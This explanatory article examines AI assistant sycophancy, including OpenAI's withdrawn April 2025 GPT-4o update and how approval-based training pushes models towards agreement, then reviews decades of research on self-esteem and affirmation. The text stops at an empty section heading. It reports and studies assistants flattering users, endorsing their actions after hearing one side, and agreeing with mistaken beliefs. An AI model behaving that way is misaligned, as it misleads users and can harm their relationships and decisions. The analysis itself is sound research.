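# Does affirming users help them? What research on raising self-esteem implies for AI assistants

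## What affirming a user means and why chatbots do it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often praise users, agree with their opinions and endorse what they have done. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when assistants do it whether or not it is warranted. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Psychologists who research self-esteem have studied for decades whether affirmation helps people.

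### The April 2025 update

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model that then produced ChatGPT's replies. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

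In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which are numerical scores for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

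OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and other areas generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users rated the model, chose between answers and used it. Some expert testers, who talk at length to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test that could block a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

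The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had partly trained on what users liked. A fault that people enjoy would have raised the score in both training and the A/B test. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. In targeted tests, it later found that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with under 6% for the newer GPT-5, according to a report in the Hungarian technology press, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026).

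### How training on approval works

Most developers of assistants use some form of approval-based training, which means training a model on signals of what users or raters like. They do this after training the model to predict text from a very large body of writing and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same message, and a paid rater or an ordinary user picks the best one. The developers collect many thousands of these choices.

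People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It gives each answer a score, r. In the most common version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

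If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to pick either response. If A scores one point higher, they pick A about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't include truth or what happens to the user afterwards, so these affect the score only as far as they affected the raters' choices.

In the last step, optimisation, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how it affects the assistant's agreement with users. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β represents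 how hard the developers optimise, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before this step the model goes along with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. If the reward model scores going along one point higher than correcting, the share of answers that go along rises to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If it scores correcting one point higher instead, the share falls to 14% with β = 1. Optimisation makes whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher more common, so the result depends on which kind raters prefer and how strongly.

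### How far raters lean towards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made an early case that chatbots lean towards agreement. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested five assistants of the time and found that the assistants commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user said they liked it or had written it. To look for the cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. A language model marked each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model used those marks to predict which answer the rater had picked.

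No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The preference for agreement looked larger when the researchers had a language model write persuasive answers that agreed with a popular misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher in 45% of cases.

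However, Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they tracked decreased. During Claude 2's training, some forms increased, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger pools made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

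A rater may reward agreement with a mistake because the agreeing reply feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, or because the rater shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement most strongly when they are rating replies to their own messages. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are close to the worst case, because the person rating the reply is usually the user who wrote the message.

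*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough check so far, weakens the simple version of the explanation. The paper, by researchers at Meta, counts agreement as sycophantic only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers graded the answers in three large sets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors compare models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response.

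When users made invalid claims about morals or about their dealings with other people, raters in Chatbot Arena leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The averages don't show this figure, which matters a good deal for personal advice. The lean was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly towards the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's votes come from the site's own users, which fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, although the three datasets differ in many other respects.

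The problem also has sources other than human approval. Developers sometimes have a language model rate answers using written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge them. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 well-meant values of this kind, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. Personal information had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

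Approval-based training pushes assistants towards pleasing answers, but the effect is modest on average and depends heavily on who rates the answers and on what. Developers could in principle train on other signals, such as whether users end up better off, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect and arrive immediately.

### Five things a reply can affirm

Affirmation, in the broadest sense, is any message that presents a person, or something of theirs, as good or right. Affirming replies differ a great deal, and a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked a reply, not what they liked about it.

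Suppose a student fails a statistics exam. When a friend says she should have started revising earlier, she shouts at the friend and walks out. That evening she tells a chatbot that she is too stupid for the course and that the friend deserved it. The chatbot could affirm at least five things.

| What the reply affirms | An example |
| --- | --- |
| Her ability or work | "You have a real gift for statistics, and one exam doesn't change that." |
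| Her worth as a person | "You're a good person, whatever grade you get." |
| Her values | "You mentioned that loyalty matters to you. Would you like to write a few lines about why?" |
| Her feelings | "That sounds like a miserable day. Anyone would be upset after failing an exam and falling out with a friend." |
| Her actions or beliefs | "You were right to walk out. A real friend wouldn't have said that." |

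The praise for her ability is a factual claim, and the only evidence in the conversation counts against it. Praise that is stronger than the work warrants is called inflated praise. Telling her that she has worth as a person is different, because no exam result could refute that.

The reply about loyalty barely praises her and leaves the affirming to her. Psychologists call this exercise values affirmation, or self-affirmation. People write about a value that matters to them, usually one unrelated to whatever is threatening them.

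Validating a user's feelings is easy to confuse with endorsing their actions, and the difference matters most in a quarrel. A chatbot validates the student's feelings when it tells her that being upset is understandable, which leaves open whether she treated her friend badly. If it tells her she was right, it endorses her action after hearing only her side. Chatbots endorse their users' actions more often than other people do. A single reply may well contain both validation and endorsement, and a user who gives it a thumbs-up approves both.

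Any of the five is sycophantic if the assistant would give it regardless of the facts. "You were right to walk out" might be sound advice if the friend had in fact been cruel, but it would still be sycophantic if the assistant would have said the same about a friend who had not been.

### Self-esteem and how psychologists measure it

Several of these replies might change what the student thinks of herself. Psychologists study this as self-esteem, which is how favourably people evaluate themselves overall, and usually measure it by questionnaire. The *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (Rosenberg, 1965) has ten statements, including "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" and "I feel that I have a number of good qualities". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strong agreement (three points) to strong disagreement (zero). Negative statements, such as "At times, I think I am no good at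 all", are scored in reverse. The total ranges from 0 to 30.

The questionnaire doesn't test whether people's views of themselves are accurate, so someone who is satisfied with herself for poor reasons gets the same score as someone with excellent ones. A high score need not mean arrogance, though. Niveau, New and Beaudoin (2021) point out in *Self-esteem Interventions in Adults* that Rosenberg meant self-acceptance and self-respect, not feelings of superiority. They also separate overall self-esteem from people's views of themselves in one area. A student's rating of her academic ability predicts her marks well, while overall self-esteem is a better predictor of broad outcomes such as well-being. Telling the student that she has a gift for statistics is aimed at her view of her academic ability, while telling her that she is a good person is aimed at her overall self-esteem.

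A person's overall self-esteem is fairly stable. The University of Maryland's *Using the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* reports that when people fill in the scale twice, their scores typically correlate at 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Self-esteem also varies from hour to hour. Psychologists call its level at a given moment state self-esteem, and Heatherton and Polivy published a separate questionnaire for it in 1991. Its items, which UC San Diego reproduces, are about the present, such as "I feel inferior to others at this moment". After reviewing earlier work, Heatherton and Polivy concluded that events can shift self-esteem temporarily but that the shifts do not appear to be large.

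In an experiment on affirmation, a questionnaire that people fill in right after a conversation can show a lift in state self-esteem, but it cannot show whether any of that lift remains the next morning.

Researchers report such differences as an effect size, written d or g. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Niveau and colleagues pooled 119 studies of attempts to raise adults' self-esteem and found d = 0.38, which would put the average participant above roughly 65% of the comparison group.

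### From affirmation to benefit

The argument that affirming replies help people by building their self-esteem depends on two claims. The first is that affirmation raises self-esteem, and the second is that higher self-esteem improves something else, such as exam results, friendships or mental health. Someone who values self-esteem for its own sake needs only the first claim, though a lift that fades within the hour would still not be worth much.

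The link from self-esteem to other benefits is more disputed. Orth and Robins (2022), in *Is high self-esteem beneficial?*, concluded that high self-esteem helps people in their relationships, school, work and health. Critics objected that these benefits appear mainly in self-reports, but Orth and Robins rejected the objection.

Even if affirmation raises self-esteem and higher self-esteem improves exam results, the combined effect can be tiny, because the two effects multiply. Suppose an assistant's replies raised a student's self-esteem by 0.38 standard deviations, as much as the interventions that Niveau and colleagues reviewed, many of which were courses of therapy, and each standard deviation of self-esteem raised exam results by 0.1 standard deviations. The student's results would then improve by 0.038 standard deviations. A study would need many thousands of participants to detect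 an effect that small.

Affirmation could also help or harm people without changing their self-esteem. If a chatbot tells a student that anyone would be upset, she might calm down and ring her friend. If it tells her that she was right to walk out, she has less reason to ring and could lose the friend, even if her self-esteem stays the same. Telling her that she has a talent the exam didn't reveal might keep her from dropping the course, or it might persuade her that she need not revise for the resit. To detect these effects, researchers have to track what people do after the conversation as well as how they feel about themselves when it ends.

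## The California task force and the dispute over what self-esteem causes

In September 1986, Governor George Deukmejian signed a law that set up the California Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility, based on the idea that higher self-esteem improves people's lives. The task force had 25 members and a public budget of $245,000 a year for three years. Psychologists have argued about the idea ever since. The two main camps now report similar, small figures for how well self-esteem predicts school results, but they still disagree about whether it is a cause.

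### A "social vaccine"

John Vasconcellos, the Democratic assemblyman who wrote the law, chaired the committee that reviewed California's spending. The state was spending billions of dollars on prisons, addiction programmes and welfare, and he saw almost none of it going towards prevention. He also had personal reasons, which he describes in his preface to *The Social Importance of Self-Esteem*, a volume of research reviews that he co-edited (Mecca, Smelser and Vasconcellos, 1989). As a boy he won awards and earned excellent grades, but he thought so little of himself that he did not vote for himself for eighth-grade president, and he lost by one vote. After many years of therapy, he came to believe that self-esteem might be a "social vaccine" that makes people less prone to harmful behaviour.

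Deukmejian vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 1985, on the grounds that researchers had studied self-esteem enough and that a university could do any remaining research. To win over conservatives, Vasconcellos added "personal and social responsibility" to the title and limited the task force to six problems: crime and violence, alcohol and drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, child abuse, long-term welfare dependency and failure at school. He told the governor that the task force would be a conservative use of taxpayers' money because helping even a few people could reduce welfare, crime and drug use.

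Professors at the University of California then reviewed the research on the six problems for the 1989 volume. Neil Smelser, a Berkeley sociologist, wrote its introduction. He had no doubt that low self-esteem helps to cause social problems ("We all know this to be true") and thought it only remained to show this scientifically. Yet he was disappointed by how weakly self-esteem was associated with its supposed consequences in every chapter. He wrote that the associations were most consistently reported to be "mixed, insignificant, or absent". Studies found no clear link with teenage pregnancy, child abuse or most alcohol and drug abuse. School achievement was one of the few exceptions.

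Smelser suggested how studies could have missed a real effect. Many had not measured self-esteem. Some harmful behaviour might also raise it. For example, a lonely teenager who starts a sexual relationship because she thinks badly of herself may feel better about herself afterwards, so a researcher who questions her then will not find a low score. These explanations could be right, but they are not evidence that the effect exists.

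The task force's members also disagreed about what self-esteem was. They set up a committee to define it, according to the California State Archives' *Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility Records*. Their eventual definition included both appreciating one's own worth and "having the character to be accountable for myself and to act responsibly towards others". A burglar would therefore lack self-esteem even if he thought highly of himself, which makes low self-esteem go with crime by definition. Smelser had warned against this kind of circularity. The Rosenberg scale avoids it by measuring only what people think of themselves.

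The task force's final report, in January 1990, made 46 recommendations, including that schools make self-esteem and responsibility part of everything they teach. One member, David Shannahoff-Khalsa, called the report propaganda and said the professors had never shown that self-esteem was a cause of any of the six problems. Vasconcellos conceded that the research on cause was not completely conclusive (*California's Newest Export*, Los Angeles Times, 1990), but said the task force had also relied on other evidence. By then 49 of the state's 58 counties had their own task forces, and Maryland and Virginia had copied the model.

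A New York Times reviewer went further than Shannahoff-Khalsa, writing in *How We Got to Be So Self-Absorbed* (2018) that "what amounts to a fraud" had set off the self-esteem boom. But the weak results had been in print since 1989, in a volume that Vasconcellos co-edited. The charge of fraud therefore applies more to what the public heard about the research than to the research itself.

### The 2003 review

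Vasconcellos once hoped that raising self-esteem would improve California's finances, since he expected people who thought well of themselves to have higher incomes and so pay more tax. Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues (2003) recall this hope in *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* The American Psychological Society had asked the four psychologists to review what high self-esteem does for people.

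They distrusted self-reports. People get a high self-esteem score by agreeing with favourable statements about themselves, so they will probably also give favourable answers about their looks, friends or marks. In a study by Diener, Wolsic and Fujita, self-esteem correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings of their own attractiveness, but at only 0.06 with other people's ratings of their full-length photographs and 0.00 with ratings of plain photographs of their faces. In another study, people with high self-esteem rated themselves as more intelligent but did no better on an IQ test.

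The reviewers therefore looked for studies that used test scores, school records or other people's ratings, and preferred those that followed people over time or ran experiments. Their 2001 database search found 15,059 publications that mentioned self-esteem in the abstract. Only "relatively few" met their standards, and their account of the search doesn't include the final number.

The best evidence was about school performance. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Hansford and Hattie covered 128 studies and more than 200,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.26 between self-esteem and performance. To find out which came first, Bachman and O'Malley followed more than 1,600 young men for eight years from tenth grade. They concluded that family background, ability and early school performance explained both their self-esteem and how far they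 went in education. Rosenberg, Schooler and Schoenbach analysed data on nearly 1,900 boys from the same project. Earlier grades had an effect of 0.15 on later self-esteem, while earlier self-esteem had an effect of 0.08 on later grades, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Among 600 Norwegian children, high self-esteem in sixth grade predicted slightly worse achievement the year after.

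Baumeister and colleagues concluded that high self-esteem is partly a result of doing well at school and has little or no effect on later marks. In an experiment that supported this view, messages meant to protect failing students' self-worth lowered their marks.

The findings for work were similar but less certain. Across 40 studies, people with higher self-esteem did slightly better at their jobs, but no study had followed employees long enough to show whether self-esteem improved their work or success raised their self-esteem. On laboratory tasks, self-esteem usually made no difference.

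Self-esteem did affect how people responded to failure. People with high self-esteem tended to keep trying, and they seemed to be better judges of when to stop. In an experiment by Di Paula and Campbell, they persisted longer than people with low self-esteem after failing once, but gave up sooner after failing repeatedly if they had something else to try. This is one of the few benefits the reviewers accepted without much hesitation.

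The most telling study on relationships compared students' ratings of their own social skills with their roommates' ratings of them. Students with high self-esteem rated themselves better at all five skills in the study, with correlations from 0.20 for handling conflict to 0.63 for starting relationships. Their roommates agreed only about starting relationships, with a weaker correlation of 0.38. In another experiment, strangers talked for ten minutes and then rated each other. They liked people with high and low self-esteem equally, but those with low self-esteem underestimated how much their partners had liked them.

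Happiness had the strongest link to self-esteem. The reviewers were persuaded that self-esteem makes people happier, although they admitted that the research had not clearly established this. They tried to avoid self-reports elsewhere but had to rely on them here, since there is hardly any other way to measure happiness.

They advised against praising people indiscriminately and recommended using praise to reward good conduct and self-improvement. They reasoned that people work partly to feel good about themselves, so a student who gets that feeling whatever she does has less reason to revise. This argument is plausible, but the long-term studies did not test it, because they measured students' self-esteem without recording what anyone had praised them for.

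### Overall self-esteem or a view of one ability

Swann, Chang-Schneider and McClarty objected in 2007 that the reviewers had looked for the wrong thing. They argued that researchers who want to predict exam results should measure students' views of their academic ability, not their overall self-esteem. In *Is the Allure of Self-Esteem a Mirage After All?*, Krueger, Vohs and Baumeister (2008) replied that they had made the same point themselves, and that they had studied overall self-esteem because the self-esteem movement wanted to raise it. They added that a belief such as "I have a number of good qualities" gives a person no guidance about what to do. Swann and colleagues answered that such beliefs do affect what people do, and cited one of Baumeister's own studies, in which people with high self-esteem persisted longer after failing.

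Both sides accept that specific beliefs predict specific results better than general self-esteem does, but this doesn't show that an assistant would help users by praising their ability rather than praising them as people. Baumeister and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that people who are good at long division usually know that they are. Their belief would predict their results very well even if it had no effect on them, in which case persuading someone else that he is good at long division would not help him divide.

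### How a cross-lagged effect works

The case for self-esteem became stronger as researchers published more long-term studies. Most of these estimate a cross-lagged effect. Researchers measure self-esteem and an outcome, such as exam marks, in the same people at two times. They then predict each person's later marks from their earlier marks and earlier self-esteem together:

later marks = a × earlier marks + b × earlier self-esteem + error

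Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the average. The number b is called the cross-lagged effect because it relates one variable to the other across a lag in time. The equation includes earlier marks because better students tend to have higher self-esteem to begin with. The effect therefore shows whether students with higher self-esteem later get better marks than others who started with the same marks. Researchers usually fit a second equation for the opposite direction, from earlier marks to later self-esteem, and both effects can be above zero.

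Suppose b is 0.1 and two students both have exactly average marks. One has average self-esteem, while the other's is one standard deviation higher, a large difference that puts her at about the 84th percentile. The equation predicts that the first student will stay at the 50th percentile for marks, and that the second will end up 0.1 standard deviations above the average, at about the 54th percentile, or four places higher in a class of a hundred.

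### The case for self-esteem in 2022

In *Is high self-esteem beneficial?*, Orth and Robins brought together the meta-analyses of cross-lagged effects, which average about 0.1. A negative effect means that people with higher self-esteem later had less of the outcome.

| Later outcome | Effect of self-esteem | Studies | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of relationships | 0.08 | 35 | 21,995 |
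| Academic achievement | 0.08 | 60 | 49,266 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.09 | 15 | 14,374 |
| Success at work | 0.08 | 6 | 3,360 |
| Resources at work | 0.10 | 6 | 2,782 |
| Income | 0.05 (could be zero) | 7 | 7,534 |
| Stress factors at work | −0.09 (could be zero) | 4 | 1,770 |
| Depression | −0.16 | 77 | 35,501 |
| Anxiety | −0.10 | 18 | 3,597 |

The result for school is hard to dismiss because all the studies behind it used grades or standardised tests, and it stayed about the same when researchers allowed for other possible causes. But the meta-analysis covered beliefs about abilities as well as overall self-esteem, and academic beliefs had the stronger effects, so the figure for overall self-esteem may be below 0.08. A Norwegian study using national records found that both kinds of self-esteem in adolescence predicted how much education people had completed by age 31, even after allowing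 for school grades and parents' social position.

Self-esteem has its largest effect on depression. The meta-analysis did not account for other causes, but the effect remained in separate studies that controlled for stressful events, lack of social support and neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood).

For health and antisocial behaviour, Orth and Robins had to rely on individual long-term studies. In one from New Zealand, teenagers with low self-esteem were more likely to be convicted of a violent crime by age 26. The link remained after researchers allowed for sex, family income and status, and teenage depression.

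The effect on school results is 0.08, the same as Rosenberg, Schooler and Schoenbach found in 1989, but they could not distinguish it from zero. Pooling 60 studies narrows the plausible range to between 0.07 and 0.09, which shows that the effect exists but is small. Baumeister's team reviewed studies one at a time, which makes a small effect easy to miss, since each study can fail to detect it.

Orth and Robins argue that small effects can still matter. People's marks and moods are fairly stable, so once a study accounts for where people started, little change is left for anything else to explain. Small advantages can also build up over many years and in several parts of life at once. They point out that doctors routinely recommend aspirin to prevent deaths from heart attacks, although its correlation with survival is only 0.02. The comparison shows that a small effect can be worth having,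 but researchers established aspirin's effect by randomly assigning people to take it or a placebo, and the figures for self-esteem do not come from experiments of that kind.

### Self-reported and objective benefits

Three members of the 2003 team replied in *Feeling good without doing good* (Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs, 2022). They cautioned that the effects, when measured objectively, depend on the outcome and the area of life. In their view, much of the apparent benefit arises because people with high self-esteem see their relationships, work and health too positively.

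Orth and Robins (2022), in *The Benefits of Self-Esteem*, answered with a list of objective outcomes that self-esteem predicts, including test scores, dropping out of school, employment, antidepressant prescriptions, heart and lung fitness, and criminal convictions. They also argued that a rosy view of one's own life cannot explain cross-lagged effects. Someone who overrates her marriage today probably overrated it in the first survey too, and the analysis controls for her earlier answer. They added, with some justification, that the 2003 reviewers had called such an analysis a highly conservative test of whether self-esteem is a cause.

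The argument works well if the bias stays the same and the first survey captures it accurately, but the bias may grow, and a short questionnaire may capture only part of it. In the meta-analysis on relationships, the effect was smaller when friends, partners or relatives judged the relationship than when people judged it themselves. Orth and Robins reply that outside judges also make mistakes and that police records miss most offences, so objective measures can understate a real benefit.

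This disagreement is partly about what should count as a benefit. A woman who becomes more satisfied with the same job is better off if the aim is well-being, which only she can report, but not if the aim is a better job. The 2003 reviewers already accepted that self-esteem probably makes people happier, so the two sides disagree least about well-being and most about performance and how others see a person.

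### Causes that nobody measured

An unmeasured cause is harder to rule out than a rosy view, and it can affect objective results too. Suppose that self-esteem has no effect on marks, but a supportive home raises both. Self-esteem then has the same correlation with earlier marks as with later marks. Call that correlation r, and call the correlation between earlier and later marks s. The cross-lagged effect works out as:

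b = r(1 − s) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.24, which is about what Hansford and Hattie found, and s is 0.7, then b is 0.076. This is almost exactly the effect in the meta-analysis on school, even though self-esteem has no effect on marks in this example. Self-esteem still helps to predict a student's later marks because one set of marks is an imperfect guide to how much her home is helping her, and her self-esteem adds some information about that.

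The calculation shows only that an effect of this size could arise without self-esteem being a cause. Researchers can test other possible causes by measuring them, and the effects on school and relationships were about as large in studies that did so. But these checks cover only the causes the researchers measured.

Allowing for more factors doesn't always give a better answer. Boden, Fergusson and Horwood allowed for 23 other factors and found that most effects of teenage self-esteem became weak or disappeared. Orth and Robins object that these included depression and anxiety, which may be part of how low self-esteem does harm. If low self-esteem makes a student depressed and depression makes her drop out, a study that compares only equally depressed students will miss that effect. A cross-lagged analysis can also understate the effect of self-esteem, because it holds earlier marks constant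 and self-esteem may already have influenced them.

Orth and Robins acknowledge that long-term studies cannot prove cause, but they argue that it is hard to think of anything besides self-esteem that would explain such varied results. But a calm temperament or a secure childhood could plausibly improve someone's marks, friendships, health and mood all at once. The 2003 reviewers also cited research finding that self-esteem overlaps so heavily with neuroticism, and with people's sense of control over their lives, that the three may reflect a single trait. The depression studies that controlled for neuroticism are the best answer to this worry, so the evidence that self-esteem is a cause is stronger for depression than for the other outcomes.

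### Self-esteem and narcissism

The two sides also disagreed about how high self-esteem relates to narcissism, a sense of being superior to other people and entitled to special treatment. In 2008, Krueger, Vohs and Baumeister called narcissism the dark side of high self-esteem. Swann and colleagues replied that the two are only modestly related, and that the more harmful parts of narcissism, such as entitlement and aggressiveness, are largely independent of self-esteem.

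Later research mostly supports Swann. Orth and Robins put the correlation between self-esteem and narcissism at about 0.3 to 0.4, and the two often predict opposite outcomes. People with high self-esteem tend to have better relationships later, while narcissists make a good first impression and then lose people's goodwill. Antisocial behaviour is associated with lower self-esteem and higher narcissism. Even the 2003 review described experiments in which narcissism, but not self-esteem, predicted how aggressively people treated someone who had insulted them.

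This is reassuring about people who simply like themselves, but less so about praise, because telling someone that she is exceptional could make her feel superior to others without giving her a steadier sense of her own worth.

### Having self-esteem and being given it

Eddie Brummelman, a developmental psychologist in Amsterdam, accepted that self-esteem brings modest benefits but warned that well-meant attempts to raise it can backfire. In *How to raise children's self-esteem?* (Brummelman, 2022), he wrote that inflated praise may lower children's self-esteem or make them narcissistic. He called for randomised trials of self-esteem programmes, and Orth and Robins agreed.

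In their 2003 review, Baumeister and colleagues wanted adults to make praise depend on good behaviour, while Brummelman and Sedikides (2020), in *Raising children with high self-esteem (but not narcissism)*, recommend unconditional regard. The two are compatible if adults praise children for what they do but value them regardless. For example, a parent can tell a daughter that her essay is weak without giving her reason to doubt that she is loved.

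Long-term studies compare people who already differ in self-esteem. For some of them, high self-esteem came with affectionate parents, loyal friends or years of success. A person who reaches the same score through a course or a chatbot may gain none of those advantages. One theory, which the 2003 reviewers discuss, treats self-esteem as an internal gauge of how well other people accept us. If this theory is right, a chatbot's approval could move the gauge without making anyone else like the user more. We could then infer little about the effects of raising self-esteem with a course or a chatbot from the better results of people who already have it.

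Orth and Robins are more hopeful, and think well-designed programmes might benefit individuals and society. But they too warn that self-esteem gained from a programme may not bring the same benefits as self-esteem that develops naturally, and that the people who most need help may react badly to affirmation. They advise schools not to adopt such programmes until researchers know which ones have lasting effects, and for whom.

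## Programmes that raise self-esteem scores

Psychologists have tested hundreds of programmes for raising self-esteem, from school lessons to therapy, and the average participant ends up with a higher score. The evidence is better for therapies in which people examine what they believe about themselves than for methods that only supply positive messages. It is much less clear whether a higher score brings other benefits.

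### Programmes for children

In 1998, Haney and Durlak published a meta-analysis of 116 programmes for children and adolescents. The programmes averaged about 16 sessions, and the children were about ten years old. Programmes designed to raise self-esteem had an average effect of 0.57 on self-esteem, while those designed to change something else, such as behaviour or social skills, had an average effect of only 0.10. Haney had already reported the main results in her master's thesis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Self-Esteem and Self-Concept Interventions* (Haney, 1995).

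More recent work on schools has found similar results. *School-based strategies to improve children's self-beliefs* (Day and Golfen, 2025) summarises a 2024 review by Jansen and colleagues, which covers children's beliefs about particular abilities as well as their self-esteem. Programmes that worked directly on children's self-beliefs had an effect size of 0.52, compared with 0.37 for physical activity and 0.27 for programmes such as social and emotional learning. Part of this advantage may come from how researchers measure success, because they ask children to describe themselves, and a course on self-esteem encourages children to do so favourably.

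Niveau and colleagues also describe a 2006 meta-analysis by O'Mara, Marsh, Craven and Debus, which covered 145 studies in children and found an average effect of 0.51. The effect was 1.16 when a programme worked on children's view of one ability, such as maths, and the researchers measured that same view. *A comprehensive multilevel model meta-analysis of self-concept interventions* (O'Mara, Marsh and Craven, 2006) reports a related analysis, which accounted for studies that contributed several results and found an average effect of 0.47.

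### Praise that tells a child something

In the 145 studies, the programmes with the largest effects used praise or feedback. O'Mara, Marsh and Craven (2005), in *Self-concept intervention research in school settings*, had reported a similar pattern, with larger effects for praise and feedback than for discussion groups and counselling. In their summary, they put praise and feedback in a single category and don't state whether the praise depended on how well a child had done. The result could come entirely from feedback that told children what they had got right, so it may not mean that an assistant helps its users by praising them.

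Chalk and Bizo (2004) compared two kinds of praise in four Year 4 classes. Two teachers gave specific praise and two gave general positive praise, and observers visited each class twice before the change and twice after it. Specific praise kept pupils on task more than general praise did and raised their view of their academic ability, but it made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed maths. With only two teachers in each group, differences between the teachers could explain the result, but it fits the advice on the research site BOLD to give specific feedback about the task rather than feedback about the child.

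Critics of the 1990s school programmes doubted that general compliments would do much. Education Week (1999) quoted the psychologist William Damon, who thought that young children could not make sense of statements like "You're unique in the world". He wrote that self-esteem cannot be "transmitted through abstract incantations".

### Therapy for low self-esteem

An adult may understand a compliment but not believe it. The best-known treatment for low self-esteem, a form of cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), addresses this problem. In CBT, people identify the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going and practise changing them. Melanie Fennell, a British clinical psychologist, set out the model behind this treatment in the late 1990s.

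As Niveau and colleagues summarise the model, bad experiences leave a person with a negative belief about herself. She then expects things to go badly and acts in ways that seem to prove the belief right. Suppose a student decided at school that she was stupid. At university she expects to embarrass herself in seminars, so she never speaks and gets no chance to see her ideas received well. Her tutor, who doesn't hear those ideas, gives her little encouragement, and she takes this as confirmation. When she gets a good mark, she decides that the questions were easy.

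The therapist first explains this circle to her. The next steps are to question the negative thoughts, look for evidence and do exercises that build confidence, as Niveau describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The student might write down "I am stupid" as a claim that could be false, then list what supports it and what doesn't, including the good mark. She might also think of other reasons for the tutor's manner.

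Then she tests a prediction. Before the next seminar she writes down that people will laugh if she speaks. She asks one question and records what happens. If nobody laughs, she has evidence she collected herself, which she can't dismiss as someone being kind. After several tests like this, she might replace the old belief with one that is more accurate but not necessarily flattering, such as "I find statistics hard, but I can follow most of it".

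Kolubinski and colleagues pooled seven studies of therapy based on Fennell's model in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of CBT interventions* (2018). Weekly sessions had an average effect of 1.12, which is very large, and one-day workshops had an effect of 0.34. The gap suggests people need time to practise. However, Niveau and colleagues found no link between a programme's length and its effect when they analysed all kinds of programme together.

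### Pairing the self with pleasant words

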